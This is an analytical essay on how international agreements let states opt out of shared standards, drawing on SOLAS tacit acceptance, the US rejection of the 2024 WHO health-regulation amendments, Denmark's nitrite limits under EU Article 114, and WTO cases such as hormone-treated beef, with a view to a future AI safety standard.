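# Opt-out and safeguard clauses in shared international standards and their misuse

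## How a majority can bind a state and how a clause can release it

An international standard is a rule that several states share, such as a rule on lifeboats on passenger ships, additives in processed meat or the reports a government sends abroad when a new disease appears. Many standards bind only the states that individually accept them. Some are adopted by vote and also bind states that voted against them or never answered the letter announcing them. Agreements that work by vote often contain an opt-out, which is any lawful way for a member to avoid a shared rule while the rule stays in force for everyone else.

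Governments have used opt-outs to protect their people where the common rule was too weak for local conditions. They have also used them to shelter domestic industries or to keep doing what the rule forbids. Anyone drafting an international safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide whether to allow opt-outs, and on what terms.

### Why technical bodies gave up unanimity

Early international organisations decided by unanimity, because governments believed that imposing a decision on an unwilling state would violate its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which ran services such as post and telegraphs, began to vote by majority instead. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) attributes the change to three things. Unanimity was impractical, the unions' remit was so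 narrow that a government gave up little with its veto, and the delegates were often technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more easily than diplomats did. The paper is a self-described rough review and takes this history mainly from a 1980 article by the legal scholar Zamora. Majority voting spread after the First World War. In the decades after the Second, about 45 per cent of international organisations used it, while 35 per cent used unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted voting, in which some members hold more votes than others.

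The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose 2014 analysis Forethought summarises, describe the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. Raising the share of votes required for a decision raises "decision costs", because more states have to agree, but lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. Under unanimity no state can be outvoted, but few decisions pass. Security organisations tend to accept this. NATO decides unanimously, as does the Council of the European Union on security questions. An AI safety standard would be technical in content but a security matter for at least some of its members, so neither the tradition of technical bodies nor that of security organisations fits it neatly.

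Shipping rules show how long a requirement for express consent can delay change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is responsible for the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. In early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the member governments, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments amended the 1960 version of SOLAS in six different years between 1966 and 1973, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of those amendments gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. An amendment could fail without any opposition if too few governments completed the paperwork to accept it.

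The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as acceptance rather than refusal. For most of the technical annexes, an amendment normally counts as accepted two years after IMO circulates it, unless more than a third of the governments object or the objecting governments' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

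This process can start with few votes. The convention's text, as the legal database i-law reproduces it, requires a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting, and at least a third of all member governments must be present. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, puts the number of parties at over 167. With 167 parties, 56 governments could hold a valid meeting and 38 of them could adopt an amendment, which would then take 56 objections to block. These figures are the legal minimum, but they show how far the burden has shifted from governments that want a new rule to those that do not.

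An outvoted government can still avoid being bound by an amendment if it objects in time. Abashidze reports criticism that this protection helps states with small administrations least, because they struggle to follow every amendment and may miss the deadline to object to one that runs against their interests.

Some states respond by not joining. Forethought attributes the absence of the United States from the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, to the lack of weighted voting there. Weighted votes and vetoes can reassure a powerful member, but a veto blocks the rule for everyone. An opt-out lets the majority adopt the rule and releases only the state that cannot accept it. The drawback is that the other members are left with a rule that does not bind everyone.

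### The kinds of release

Treaties provide for release in six main ways.

- An objection is a notice, given within a fixed time after the adoption of a rule, that the rule will not bind the state giving it. A member of the International Whaling Commission can escape a new catch limit this way.
- A reservation is a statement, made on joining a treaty, that excludes or changes one of its provisions for that state. A government might join a human rights treaty, for instance, but refuse the article that sends disputes to an international court.
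- A safeguard clause lets a member depart from a shared rule on stated grounds, usually subject to review. Denmark used one to keep tighter limits on nitrite in meat than European Union law required.
- An exception is a standing provision that makes an otherwise forbidden measure lawful if it meets set conditions. World trade law forbids most import bans but allows one that is necessary to protect human health.
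- A scope exclusion places an activity outside an agreement altogether. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence.
- A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the whole agreement, usually after a period of notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty asks for three months.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, addresses this in a guideline in *Reservations to Treaties*. If a state excludes a provision when it joins a treaty, its statement counts as a reservation even where the treaty expressly invites parties to exclude that provision. The category therefore depends largely on timing, since a refusal on joining is a reservation, while a refusal after a later vote is an objection. Classifying a statement as a reservation does not settle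 whether that use is proper, and a reservation can be impermissible. As the Commission put it, "Defining is not the same thing as regulating".

Trade lawyers also use "safeguard" in a different sense. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty underlying world trade law, lets a government temporarily restrict imports when a surge of them causes or threatens serious injury to home producers. The declared purpose is to protect those producers, and the government need not cite any danger to health or safety. It would be an abuse to protect home producers by invoking a safeguard clause of the kind Denmark used. Below, "safeguard clause" never means import relief under Article XIX.

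### Five features of an opt-out

Two clauses with the same name can work very differently, depending on five features. The most basic is the ground, the reason a state must have to use the clause. A clause may require evidence of a health problem particular to the country, allow a broad appeal to security, or require no reason at all. If the ground is narrow, other members can check whether the state meets it.

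It matters just as much whether a state departs from a standard by being stricter or looser. A stricter rule leaves the common minimum intact and mostly inconveniences foreign exporters, who must meet an extra requirement, so it naturally raises suspicion of protectionism. A looser rule falls below the minimum. If the harm can cross borders, neighbouring states carry part of the risk and will suspect evasion.

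Clauses also differ in who decides whether their conditions are met. Under a self-judging clause, the state invoking it decides for itself. Under other clauses, the other members, a commission or a court makes the decision or at least reviews it. Outside reviewers often apply a necessity test, asking whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim.

A time limit can provide some of the scrutiny that a reviewer would. A state whose release lapses after a year or two must make its case again with newer evidence, while a release with no end date can outlast the need for it. The last factor is the burden on the state that uses the clause, which may be the work of proving its case, the loss of votes or benefits, retaliation by trading partners, or only some criticism. When that burden is close to nothing, little deters a government with a weak reason from using the clause.

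The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of release. Individual treaties vary.

| Kind of release | Ground allowed | Stricter or looser | Who decides | How long it lasts | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Usually none needed | Usually looser | The state alone | Until the state withdraws it | Mostly criticism |
| Reservation | Usually none needed, but it must fit the treaty's purpose | Usually looser | The state, though other parties may object | Until the state withdraws it | Other parties may claim the same release towards it |
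| Safeguard clause | Stated needs, such as health or the environment | Depends on the clause | The state proposes; an outside body usually reviews | While the need lasts, or a fixed term | Evidence and procedure |
| Exception | Listed aims and conditions | Often a stricter national measure | The state first, a tribunal if another member complains | While the conditions hold | Litigation, and retaliation if it loses and does not comply |
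| Scope exclusion | None to prove; the activity is outside the agreement | Looser | The drafters in advance; in practice the state classifies its own activity | As long as the agreement | None |
| Withdrawal clause | Sometimes a stated ground, often none | Looser, across the whole agreement | The state alone | Until the state rejoins | Loss of membership and its benefits |

### A release that needs no reasons

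The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) set out what governments must do to detect, report and contain disease outbreaks. An amendment to the regulations binds every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation before a deadline, which makes them an unusually clear case of treating silence as consent. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, contrasts them with the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which requires ratification before it can enter into force.

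The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024. These included a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of member states to oversee implementation. The WHO notified its members on 19 September 2024, which gave them ten months to reject the amendments. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline.

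The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus, as the European Union noted in its decision on them, so the United States had not been outvoted. But a new American administration took office before the deadline for objections, and the right to object protected it from being bound by amendments its predecessor had not blocked.

HHS, the US health department, gave the reasons for the rejection in a joint statement with the State Department, objecting to vague terms, a wider role for the WHO in domestic health policy and what it described as a duty to adopt digital health documents. HHS's release of the same day, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), also claimed that the WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. Supporters of the amendments read them differently. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health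 Regulations (IHR)* states that the WHO's recommendations in an emergency remain non-binding, and *Update from the World Health Organization*, by two WHO officials, Shideed and Barragán Montes, describes the health documents as digital or non-digital. The American reading looks wrong on both points, but this made no legal difference, because the regulations do not require a state to give reasons for a rejection and nobody is responsible for reviewing any it gives.

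Leaving the WHO would not have kept the United States from being bound by the amendments. The withdrawal it had already announced took effect only on 22 January 2026 (HHS, *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, 2026), four months after the amendments entered into force. The joint statement of July 2025 states explicitly that the amendments would have become binding regardless of the withdrawal.

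Ten other governments also rejected the 2024 amendments, but most of the eleven did not object to the content. Seven said that they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. One of the seven was Germany, whose constitution requires a law and whose cabinet adopted the bill three days before the deadline. An earlier amendment, meant to make the rules change faster, had cut the time for rejecting amendments from eighteen months to ten, and this probably caused some of the rejections. According to a 2026 count by Shideed and Barragán Montes, the amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 parties, including Germany.

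The earlier text of the regulations continues to apply to a state that rejects the new one. The state can withdraw its rejection at any time, and the regulations set no penalty for rejecting. However, rejection creates practical problems for both that state and the other members. If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will use a level of alert that the rejecting states have not accepted, and it is unclear whether those states may sit on the new committee.

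It is harder for a state to reject part of an amendment than to reject all of it. The regulations treat a partial rejection as a reservation, which must be compatible with their object and purpose and should include reasons. The other parties then have three months to object. If a third of them do and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can reject it by majority vote. The amendment then stays out of force for that state until it withdraws the reservation.

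## The European Union's "major needs" clause and Denmark's limits on nitrite in meat

A member of the European Union (EU) that wants to keep a national rule in place of a common one must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, before it can lawfully apply that rule, whereas a government can reject an amendment to the WHO's health regulations without having to convince anyone. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the EU procedure. It is also the main legal basis for harmonisation measures, which are EU laws that replace differing national rules with one common rule so that firms can sell the same product in every member state. The EU has used it for laws ranging from noise limits for lawnmowers to the AI Act.

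### The price of majority voting

Until 1987, harmonisation measures generally needed the agreement of every government. The Single European Act, a treaty reform, came into force that year. To complete the internal market by 1992, it introduced decisions by qualified majority, a weighted majority of the ministers in the Council. Other governments could now outvote a country with strict environmental or health rules and force it to relax them. *The 'Environmental Guarantee' on the Rise?* (Bär and Albin, 2000) reports that the negotiators added an opt-out at the last minute to secure agreement on majority voting. Scandinavians came to call it the "environmental guarantee". A legal report for the UK government's review of EU powers also describes the opt-out as a concession made to obtain qualified majority voting.

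The original clause let a state "apply" its own rules after a majority had adopted a measure, but lawyers disagreed about whether this covered new rules or only existing ones. They also disagreed about whether a government that had voted for a measure could use the clause, and whether it could apply its national rule before the Commission had confirmed it. The Commission had no deadline for deciding. The Netherlands asked in May 1992 to keep its strict limits on cadmium, a toxic metal, and still had no answer more than six years later.

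The question of timing became pressing in a dispute over pentachlorophenol (PCP), a toxic wood preservative. In 1989 Germany had banned almost all commercial use of PCP, including preparations containing more than 0.01 per cent. A 1991 EU directive set the limit at 0.1 per cent and exempted several uses, including wood treatment. Germany and three other governments voted against it. Germany then asked to keep its ban. The Commission agreed in December 1992, and France challenged the decision in court. France argued that Germany had not shown the ban to be justified or proportionate, and that a state could rely on the clause only if its own circumstances were unusual.

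In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approval of the PCP ban because the Commission had described the ban and the dangers of PCP, then declared the conditions met without explaining why. The court did not decide whether the ban was justified. It also held that a state may not apply its own rule until the Commission has approved it, since harmonisation would achieve little if every state could keep applying its old law in the meantime.

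The Commission approved the German ban again four months later, and in 1996 it approved a Danish ban on the same chemical. These were the only two requests that had succeeded among the first ten that Bär and Albin counted. The Commission had not ruled on the other eight.

The Treaty of Amsterdam, which took effect in 1999, rewrote the clause to settle these disputes. A government can now use it regardless of how it voted, even if the measure passed unanimously. The treaty treated keeping old rules separately from introducing new ones, gave the Commission a deadline and made it clearer that the state making the request must give reasons. In the last minutes of the talks, the negotiators also added a requirement that the national rule must not be an obstacle to the functioning of the internal market.

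### How Article 114 works

The consolidated treaty (European Union, 2020) treats old and new national rules very differently. Paragraph 4 allows a state to keep a rule that it already had when the EU adopted the common one, but only on grounds of the "major needs" in Article 36 or the protection of the environment or the working environment. Article 36 lists public morality, public policy, public security, the health and life of humans, animals and plants, national treasures, and industrial and commercial property. A government cannot ask to keep a rule because its manufacturers would lose sales without it.

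Paragraph 5 applies to a rule that a state wants to introduce after the EU has harmonised. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to itself that arose after the EU adopted the common rule. The request fails if any of these conditions is not met. New rules are treated more strictly than existing ones because the EU's legislators can take existing national rules into account when they write a common one, whereas a new national rule undoes part of what they have just agreed.

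Paragraph 5 does not mention public health. Bär and Albin reported that participants in the negotiations informally attributed the omission to an editorial mistake, and they argued for counting health as part of environmental protection. The later report for the UK government interprets the paragraph as excluding health. Under paragraph 8, a state that discovers a new danger to health can raise it with the Commission, which must immediately consider whether to propose EU action. The meaning of "specific" was also unclear. Drafts from June 1997 used "regional" instead, which suggests that the negotiators wanted to cover more than local geography. Bär and Albin interpreted "specific" as allowing more than one state to have the same problem.

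To use either paragraph, a state must notify the Commission of its rule and its reasons, and it bears the burden of proof. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the rule. It can extend this period by up to six months if the matter is complex and human health is not in danger. If the Commission does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. Under the IMO and WHO procedures, by contrast, a state that stays silent is bound.

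Even a rule with a good reason behind it has to pass three checks:

- It must not discriminate arbitrarily, for example by treating imports worse than identical domestic goods.
- It must not be a disguised restriction on trade, which is a measure presented as protecting health, security or the environment that in fact shields home producers. World trade law uses the same words.
- It must not be an obstacle to the functioning of the internal market. Read literally, this test from the last minutes at Amsterdam would defeat every request, because any national departure from a common product rule obstructs trade to some degree. Bär and Albin argued that it could only mean a disproportionate obstacle, and the Commission now applies it that way.

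After an approval, paragraph 7 requires the Commission to examine immediately whether to propose changing the common rule. Under paragraph 9, the Commission or another member state can go directly to the Court of Justice, without the usual preliminary steps, if it believes that a government is misusing the article.

Paragraph 10 requires harmonisation measures to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets a state take provisional measures for one of the non-economic reasons in Article 36, subject to EU control. A government can use such a clause to take a dangerous product off the market at once and defend the decision afterwards. This fills part of the gap in paragraph 5, because health is one of the permitted reasons.

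Article 114 does not explicitly require a national rule to be stricter than the EU's. Bär and Albin wrote that lawyers commonly believe the rule must be stricter, but cited one who disagreed. The Commission treats the requirement as settled, and its decisions describe paragraph 4 as a right to maintain "more stringent" provisions. The question eventually arose over Denmark's nitrite rules, because one Danish limit ended up looser than the EU's.

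### Denmark's case in court

Manufacturers add nitrite to bacon, ham, sausages and other cured meats to stop bacteria from growing, especially *Clostridium botulinum*, which causes botulism, a life-threatening form of food poisoning. But nitrite can also form nitrosamines in the meat, and some nitrosamines cause cancer. Lowering the nitrite limit reduces the cancer risk, but a very low limit could let the bacteria multiply.

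The EU harmonised its rules on food additives in 1995. Denmark voted against the directive because it considered the provisions on nitrites, nitrates and sulphites inadequate to protect health, and it asked to keep its own rules. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 October 1999* (1999) rejected the request on the ground that the Danish rules were disproportionate to the aim of protecting public health.

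Denmark sued and won in part. The European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003), notes that no state had previously challenged a refusal in court. The Court now had to decide whether a state needs unusual circumstances to keep a stricter rule, a question France had raised in the PCP case and the Court had left open. It held that a state needs neither unusual circumstances nor new scientific evidence to keep an existing rule. Assessments of health risks are uncertain, and a government may judge the same evidence differently from the EU's legislators. It must still prove that its rule gives more protection than the EU's and goes no further than necessary.

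The judges upheld the Commission's refusal on sulphites, preservatives used in products such as wine and dried fruit, because the EU limits appeared sufficient in the light of a 1994 opinion by the Scientific Committee for Food, which advised the EU. They annulled the refusal on nitrites and nitrates because the Commission had not taken enough account of the committee's 1995 opinion, which questioned the EU's nitrite limits. The judgment gives governments a right to disagree with the EU about risk, but that right seems much more useful to a government with an independent scientific opinion on its side.

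### Sixteen years of renewals

The EU revised its additive rules in 2006, and Denmark applied again in November 2007. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 May 2008* (2008) approved the Danish nitrite limits for two years. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 May 2010* (2010) renewed the approval for five years, and renewals of about three years each followed in 2015, 2018 and 2021.

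Denmark had to submit new data each time. The 2010 approval required Denmark to keep collecting evidence on whether the EU limits would protect Danish consumers well enough, and required the European Commission to monitor how much nitrite manufacturers used in the rest of the EU. *Commission Decision (EU) 2015/826 of 22 May 2015* describes the results.

Some of the Danish data did not help Denmark's case. Estimates based on 384 analyses of processed meat put the average intake of nitrite below the acceptable daily intake, the amount that scientists consider safe to eat every day. Relative to their body weight, children aged four and five took in three times as much nitrite as adults. Denmark replied that the acceptable daily intake was the wrong measure because it did not account for the nitrosamines that nitrite forms in meat.

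Two governments commented on the 2015 request. Sweden considered the Danish rules well founded. The Czech Republic accepted that Denmark could impose stricter limits on its own producers but wanted it to admit meat from other member states that met the EU limits. That would have removed the barrier to trade but made the rule much less useful, since Danes would have eaten imported meat with more nitrite in it.

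The Commission's monitoring gave some support to Denmark's view that the EU limits were higher than necessary. A study it completed in 2014 found that, with some exceptions, manufacturers typically added less nitrite to non-sterilised meat than the EU allowed, but more than Denmark allowed. In 2017 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, found that people could exceed the acceptable daily intake once all sources of nitrite in the diet were counted. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2108 of 6 October 2023* (2023) then cut the limits from 9 October 2025. Denmark can take only some of the credit, because EFSA was already due to re-evaluate nitrites under a 2010 regulation. But the Commission had passed the Danish data to EFSA for that review, and had commissioned part of its own research because of its approvals of Denmark's limits.

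The table compares the limits in milligrams of sodium nitrite added per kilogram of meat. The new EU regulation states its limits as nitrite ion, which gives lower figures for the same amount. Its general limit of 80 equals 120 as sodium nitrite, the measure Denmark uses, so comparing 80 directly with Denmark's 60 would understate the difference between the two rules.

| Product | Danish limit in the 2023 order | EU limit before 9 October 2025 | EU limit from that date |
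|---|---|---|---|
| Most meat products | 60 | 150 | 120 |
| Fermented salami | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Heat-treated, semi-preserved | 150 | 150 | 120 |
| Heat-treated, fully preserved (sterilised) | 150 | 100 | 82 |

### The 2024 decision

Denmark's approval was due to expire in May 2024, and it applied for another in November 2023. No other government commented this time. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1225 of 30 April 2024* (2024), the European Commission first examined whether Denmark still had a genuine health reason. Most of the cured meat that Danes eat falls under the limit of 60. The EU limits would allow, but not require, manufacturers to add more nitrite, and the Commission accepted that Danish consumers might eat more of it as a result.

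Denmark had recorded no botulism case caused by meat products since 1980 and none from any source since 2006, which answered the concern that low nitrite limits would make meat unsafe. Denmark and EFSA still disagreed about nitrosamines. Denmark holds that more added nitrite leads to more nitrosamines of every type, while EFSA found such a link only for the non-volatile type. The Commission did not try to settle this. It noted that the Danish limits were compatible with the opinions of the EU's scientific bodies, and after the 2003 judgment it did not need Denmark and EFSA to agree on everything.

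The Commission quickly found that the limits do not discriminate, because they apply equally to Danish and imported meat. It spent more time on whether they were a disguised restriction on trade. It reasoned that a stricter national rule keeps out goods that are legal elsewhere and is therefore "liable to constitute a disguised restriction of trade". According to Danish figures, however, imports of selected meat products from other member states grew between 1994 and 2019 and fell by only 2.5 per cent between 2020 and 2022. None of the 302 samples that Denmark analysed between 2020 and 2022 exceeded the Danish limits, and foreign products typically contained no more nitrite than Danish ones. The Commission found no evidence that the rules served to protect Danish producers and concluded that they were not a disguised restriction. For similar reasons, it found that they were not a disproportionate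 obstacle to the internal market.

The data were weaker than this conclusion might suggest. Denmark supplied the trade figures itself, and the samples came from meat already on sale in Denmark, so they excluded products whose makers had given up on the Danish market.

Denmark's rules exclude some foreign meat. In certain traditional curing methods, producers cannot control how much nitrite the meat absorbs, so the EU limits only the amount left at the end of production. Danish law limits only the amount added, and products without such a limit cannot be sold in Denmark. Yet Denmark allows more than its usual 60 milligrams per kilogram in some of its own specialities, including 100 in *rullepølse*, a rolled-meat sausage, and 150 in *spegeskinke*, a cured ham.

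Although an exporter might suspect that this is meant to favour Danish producers, Denmark also allows no nitrite in traditional Danish meatballs and liver pâté, which is hard to explain as protectionism. Together with the rise in imports, that ban suggests the rules are meant to protect health. But the Commission relied on an absence of contrary evidence, and it depended largely on other governments to supply any. Those governments were silent in 2024, which may have mattered as much as the Danish statistics.

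The Danish limit of 150 for semi-preserved and fully preserved heat-treated meat was a problem for the request, because the EU would allow only 120 or 82 from October 2025. For fully preserved products the Danish limit seems to have been looser even earlier, since the old EU limit for sterilised meat was 100, although the Commission did not comment on this in its decision. The Commission approved the 150 limit only until 9 October 2025. It also required Denmark to apply the EU's new limits on the nitrite remaining in finished products, which Danish law did not have. Denmark could therefore keep its own rules only where they gave more protection than the EU's.

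The looser limit does not appear to have been a hidden favour to Danish industry. *Høring om udkast til bekendtgørelse om tilsætninger mv. til fødevarer* (2024) is a consultation letter from the Danish food authority, Fødevarestyrelsen, on the order that would repeal the limit. It reports that the trade association for farming and food did not expect the repeal to be a significant burden, partly because producers would have to meet the stricter EU limits anyway when they sold to other member states.

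The remaining Danish limits have no fixed end date and stay in force until the EU sets equal or lower limits. Fødevarestyrelsen's *Orienteringsnotat om nye maksimalgrænseværdier for tilsætning af nitrit* (2024), a briefing note to the Danish parliament, points out that all the earlier approvals had been temporary. Denmark no longer has to reapply every few years, but this also removes the occasions on which it had to produce new data and other governments could respond.

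### Where requests have failed

Denmark had the advantage of defending an old rule, while the Austrian province of Upper Austria wanted to introduce a new one. It planned to ban genetically modified organisms to protect organic and traditional farming and natural biodiversity. An EU directive already governed their release, so Austria had to meet the conditions of paragraph 5. According to the report for the UK government, EFSA found no new scientific evidence to justify a ban and nothing to show that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems. The Commission refused the request, and both EU courts upheld the refusal, the Court of Justice in case C-439/05 P in 2007. Austria's failure to prove that the province had a specific problem was enough to decide the case. The Commission also rejected a similar request from Poland for lack of new evidence.

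Opposition to genetically modified crops continued after these defeats. In 2015 the EU adopted Directive 2015/412, which allows member states to restrict or ban their cultivation for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy and socio-economic effects. A ban must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, so a government does not have to dispute the science to obtain one. Seventeen member states and four regions soon used the directive to prevent a modified maize from being grown in their territory. Much of the opposition had been about the kind of farming people wanted, but Article 114 had forced governments to present it as a scientific claim that they could not support. The directive let them state their reasons more honestly. It also limited the damage to the internal market, because it covers only cultivation and not trade in the products.

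The courts have also overruled the Commission for rejecting a stricter national limit too quickly. The Netherlands wanted a stricter limit on soot from new diesel vehicles because of its poor air quality, but the Commission found no problem specific to the country. In 2008, in case C-405/07 P, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the Commission had failed to consider recent air quality data from the Dutch government. By then the EU had adopted a tighter soot limit of its own, so the ruling probably came too late to make much difference to emissions.

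A state can also be refused permission to keep an existing rule if it cannot show that the rule is stricter. Germany wanted to keep its limits on heavy metals in toys after the EU adopted new ones in 2009. The German limits were based on how much of a metal a child's body could absorb, while the EU limits were based on how much could escape from the toy. Once converted for comparison, the German limits for antimony, arsenic and mercury were stricter for material that a child might scrape off a toy, but looser for dry or liquid material. The Commission refused to let Germany keep them, and in 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in case C-360/14 P because Germany had not proved that its limits gave children more protection.

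### Whether prior review is too slow and too strict

Critics of prior approval can point to Denmark, which voted against the additives directive in 1995, won in court in 2003 and received its first approval for the nitrite limits in 2008. A government that believes its people are in danger may not be willing to wait thirteen years. Denmark apparently did not wait, since Fødevarestyrelsen states that the country has maintained its stricter rules since 1995, including the years after the Commission refused them.

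The Commission is independent of the member governments, but it is not an entirely neutral reviewer because it also proposes the harmonisation measures they ask to depart from. In the nitrite case, it defended the EU limits without taking proper account of a scientific opinion that questioned them, and it took a lawsuit to correct this.

The conditions may also discourage governments from asking. *Differentiated Integration or Uniform Regime?* (2017), a study of national departures from internal market law, found only a modest number of requests under paragraphs 4 and 5. It suggested that the narrow grounds and a "rigid" reading of the procedure by the Commission and the courts might explain this. According to the report for the UK government, member states had made little use of the two paragraphs except for genetically modified organisms. The Official Journal of the European Union (2020)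 also refers to decisions of January 2006 on limits for cadmium in fertilisers that Sweden, Finland and Austria had notified.

The small number of requests does not prove that governments have gone without protection they needed. Bär and Albin found that some governments had threatened during negotiations to use the opt-out, to get a stricter common rule. When the threat works, the government has no need to apply, and consumers in every member state get the extra protection. The 2017 study similarly concluded that departures from EU rules can help the EU learn and may eventually make its rules more uniform. Nitrite fits this description. The gap between Denmark's usual limit and the EU's general one has narrowed from 90 milligrams per kilogram to 60 because the EU lowered its limit.

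Much of the delay also came before the current deadline existed. Since 2007 the Commission has answered Denmark's requests in about six months, nearly all the time allowed. Its decisions of 2015, 2021 and 2024 came one to three days before Denmark's rules would have been approved automatically. In return for the wait, other governments know what Denmark is doing, have seen its data and have had a chance to object, which is more than most other opt-outs give them.

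A six-month wait does little harm when the danger is a cancer risk that builds up over decades of eating cured meat, and even less when the state already has its rule in place. It would do far more harm if a product suddenly turned out to be dangerous. For such cases the EU relies on the safeguard clauses under paragraph 10, which let a government act first and face review afterwards.

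## How trade tribunals tell protection of health from protectionism

Many cattle farmers in North America give their animals growth hormones. During the 1980s the EU banned the practice and stopped importing meat from treated cattle, which shut out much American and Canadian beef. In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had to decide whether to adopt residue limits for five of the hormones. A limit would imply that meat with residues below it was safe to eat.

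According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, Spain, on behalf of the EU's member states, proposed adjourning the debate until after a scientific conference the EU planned for later that year. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer objected to the secrecy and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex, a threat that several EU governments immediately disowned. At the same session, a motion to adjourn the debate on a hormone that raises milk production passed by 33 votes to 31.

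Codex standards are voluntary, and in October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the new limits did not bind Codex members (Hansard 1995). But they had gained legal weight when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January of that year, because two of its agreements use international standards as a yardstick for national rules.

### What a government must show to depart from a standard

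The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules against dangers such as pests, animal diseases and residues in food. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers most other product rules, including labels and technical specifications. Under both, a national rule that follows the international standard has a legal presumption in its favour, while a government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice. So although a majority in Codex cannot bind the minority, it can weaken the minority's position in a trade dispute by adopting a standard.

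Governments have therefore fought over Codex votes. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that the limits would make it easier for exporters such as the United States to challenge countries like China. This time the EU asked for the secret ballot, the US agriculture department reported (USDA, 2012). When Codex adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, the American delegation protested that members had not had time to consider the guidelines' effect under the WTO agreements, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission.

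Four provisions of the SPS Agreement matter most to a government that wants a stricter rule than the standard:

- Article 3.3 lets it seek more protection than the standard gives, if it has a scientific justification or has chosen its level of protection in line with Article 5.
- Article 5.1 requires it to base the rule on an assessment of the risks.
- Article 5.5 tells it to avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in the protection it seeks in different situations, if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
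- Article 2.3 forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, and disguised restrictions in general.

The TBT Agreement is less demanding about science. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical rules, unless a standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, for instance because of the country's climate. Under the necessity test in Article 2.2, a rule must not restrict trade more than its aim requires. Legitimate aims include, but are not limited to, health, the environment, national security and the prevention of deception.

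A WTO member can apply its rule at once, whereas Denmark needed the European Commission's approval before it could lawfully apply its nitrite limits. The member has to defend its rule only if another member complains. A panel, usually of three people, hears the complaint. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, until it stopped functioning in 2019.

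### The hormones case

In early 1996 EU agriculture ministers kept the hormone ban and tightened the controls, although independent scientists at the EU's scientific conference had just concluded that five of the hormones were safe under prescribed conditions. The Independent reported that only Britain objected. The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO that year. In 1997 a panel found that the EU had no proper risk assessment, had departed from the Codex standards without justification, and had imposed a disguised restriction on trade.

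The WTO Appellate Body's ruling in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) rejected much of the panel's reasoning, which had in effect required members to conform to Codex standards. The judges said this would turn recommendations into binding rules, and that they could not lightly assume sovereign states had agreed to that. They also described a member's freedom to choose a higher level of protection as a right in itself rather than an exception, so the complaining governments had to make an initial case against the ban before the EU had to defend it.

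The EU still needed a risk assessment, but the Appellate Body took a broad view of what could count as one. A government can rely on someone else's assessment, follow a respected minority of scientists, and act on a risk without proving that it reaches a minimum size. It can also consider risks outside the laboratory, "in the real world where people live and work and die".

However, the EU's evidence did not address the risk that the ban was supposed to prevent. Most studies of residues in meat from treated cattle had found the hormones safe. Reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer linked the hormones to cancer but did not cover the small residues that remain in meat. One of the panel's scientific advisers thought there might be a risk of up to one in a million, but he had not studied those residues either. The EU had almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol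 acetate. The United States and Canada had assessed it and kept their assessments confidential, but this did not excuse the EU's lack of an assessment.

The EU's argument about misuse was stronger. The studies that found the hormones safe assumed that farmers followed good veterinary practice, but Europe had seen scandals over black-market drugs. The Appellate Body corrected the panel, which had refused to treat poor enforcement as part of a risk assessment. But the EU had never assessed the danger. Its best evidence was a conference paper that gave a theoretical framework for studying misuse and did not investigate what happened on farms in exporting countries or at the EU's borders. The ban therefore broke Article 5.1 and, as a result, Article 3.3.

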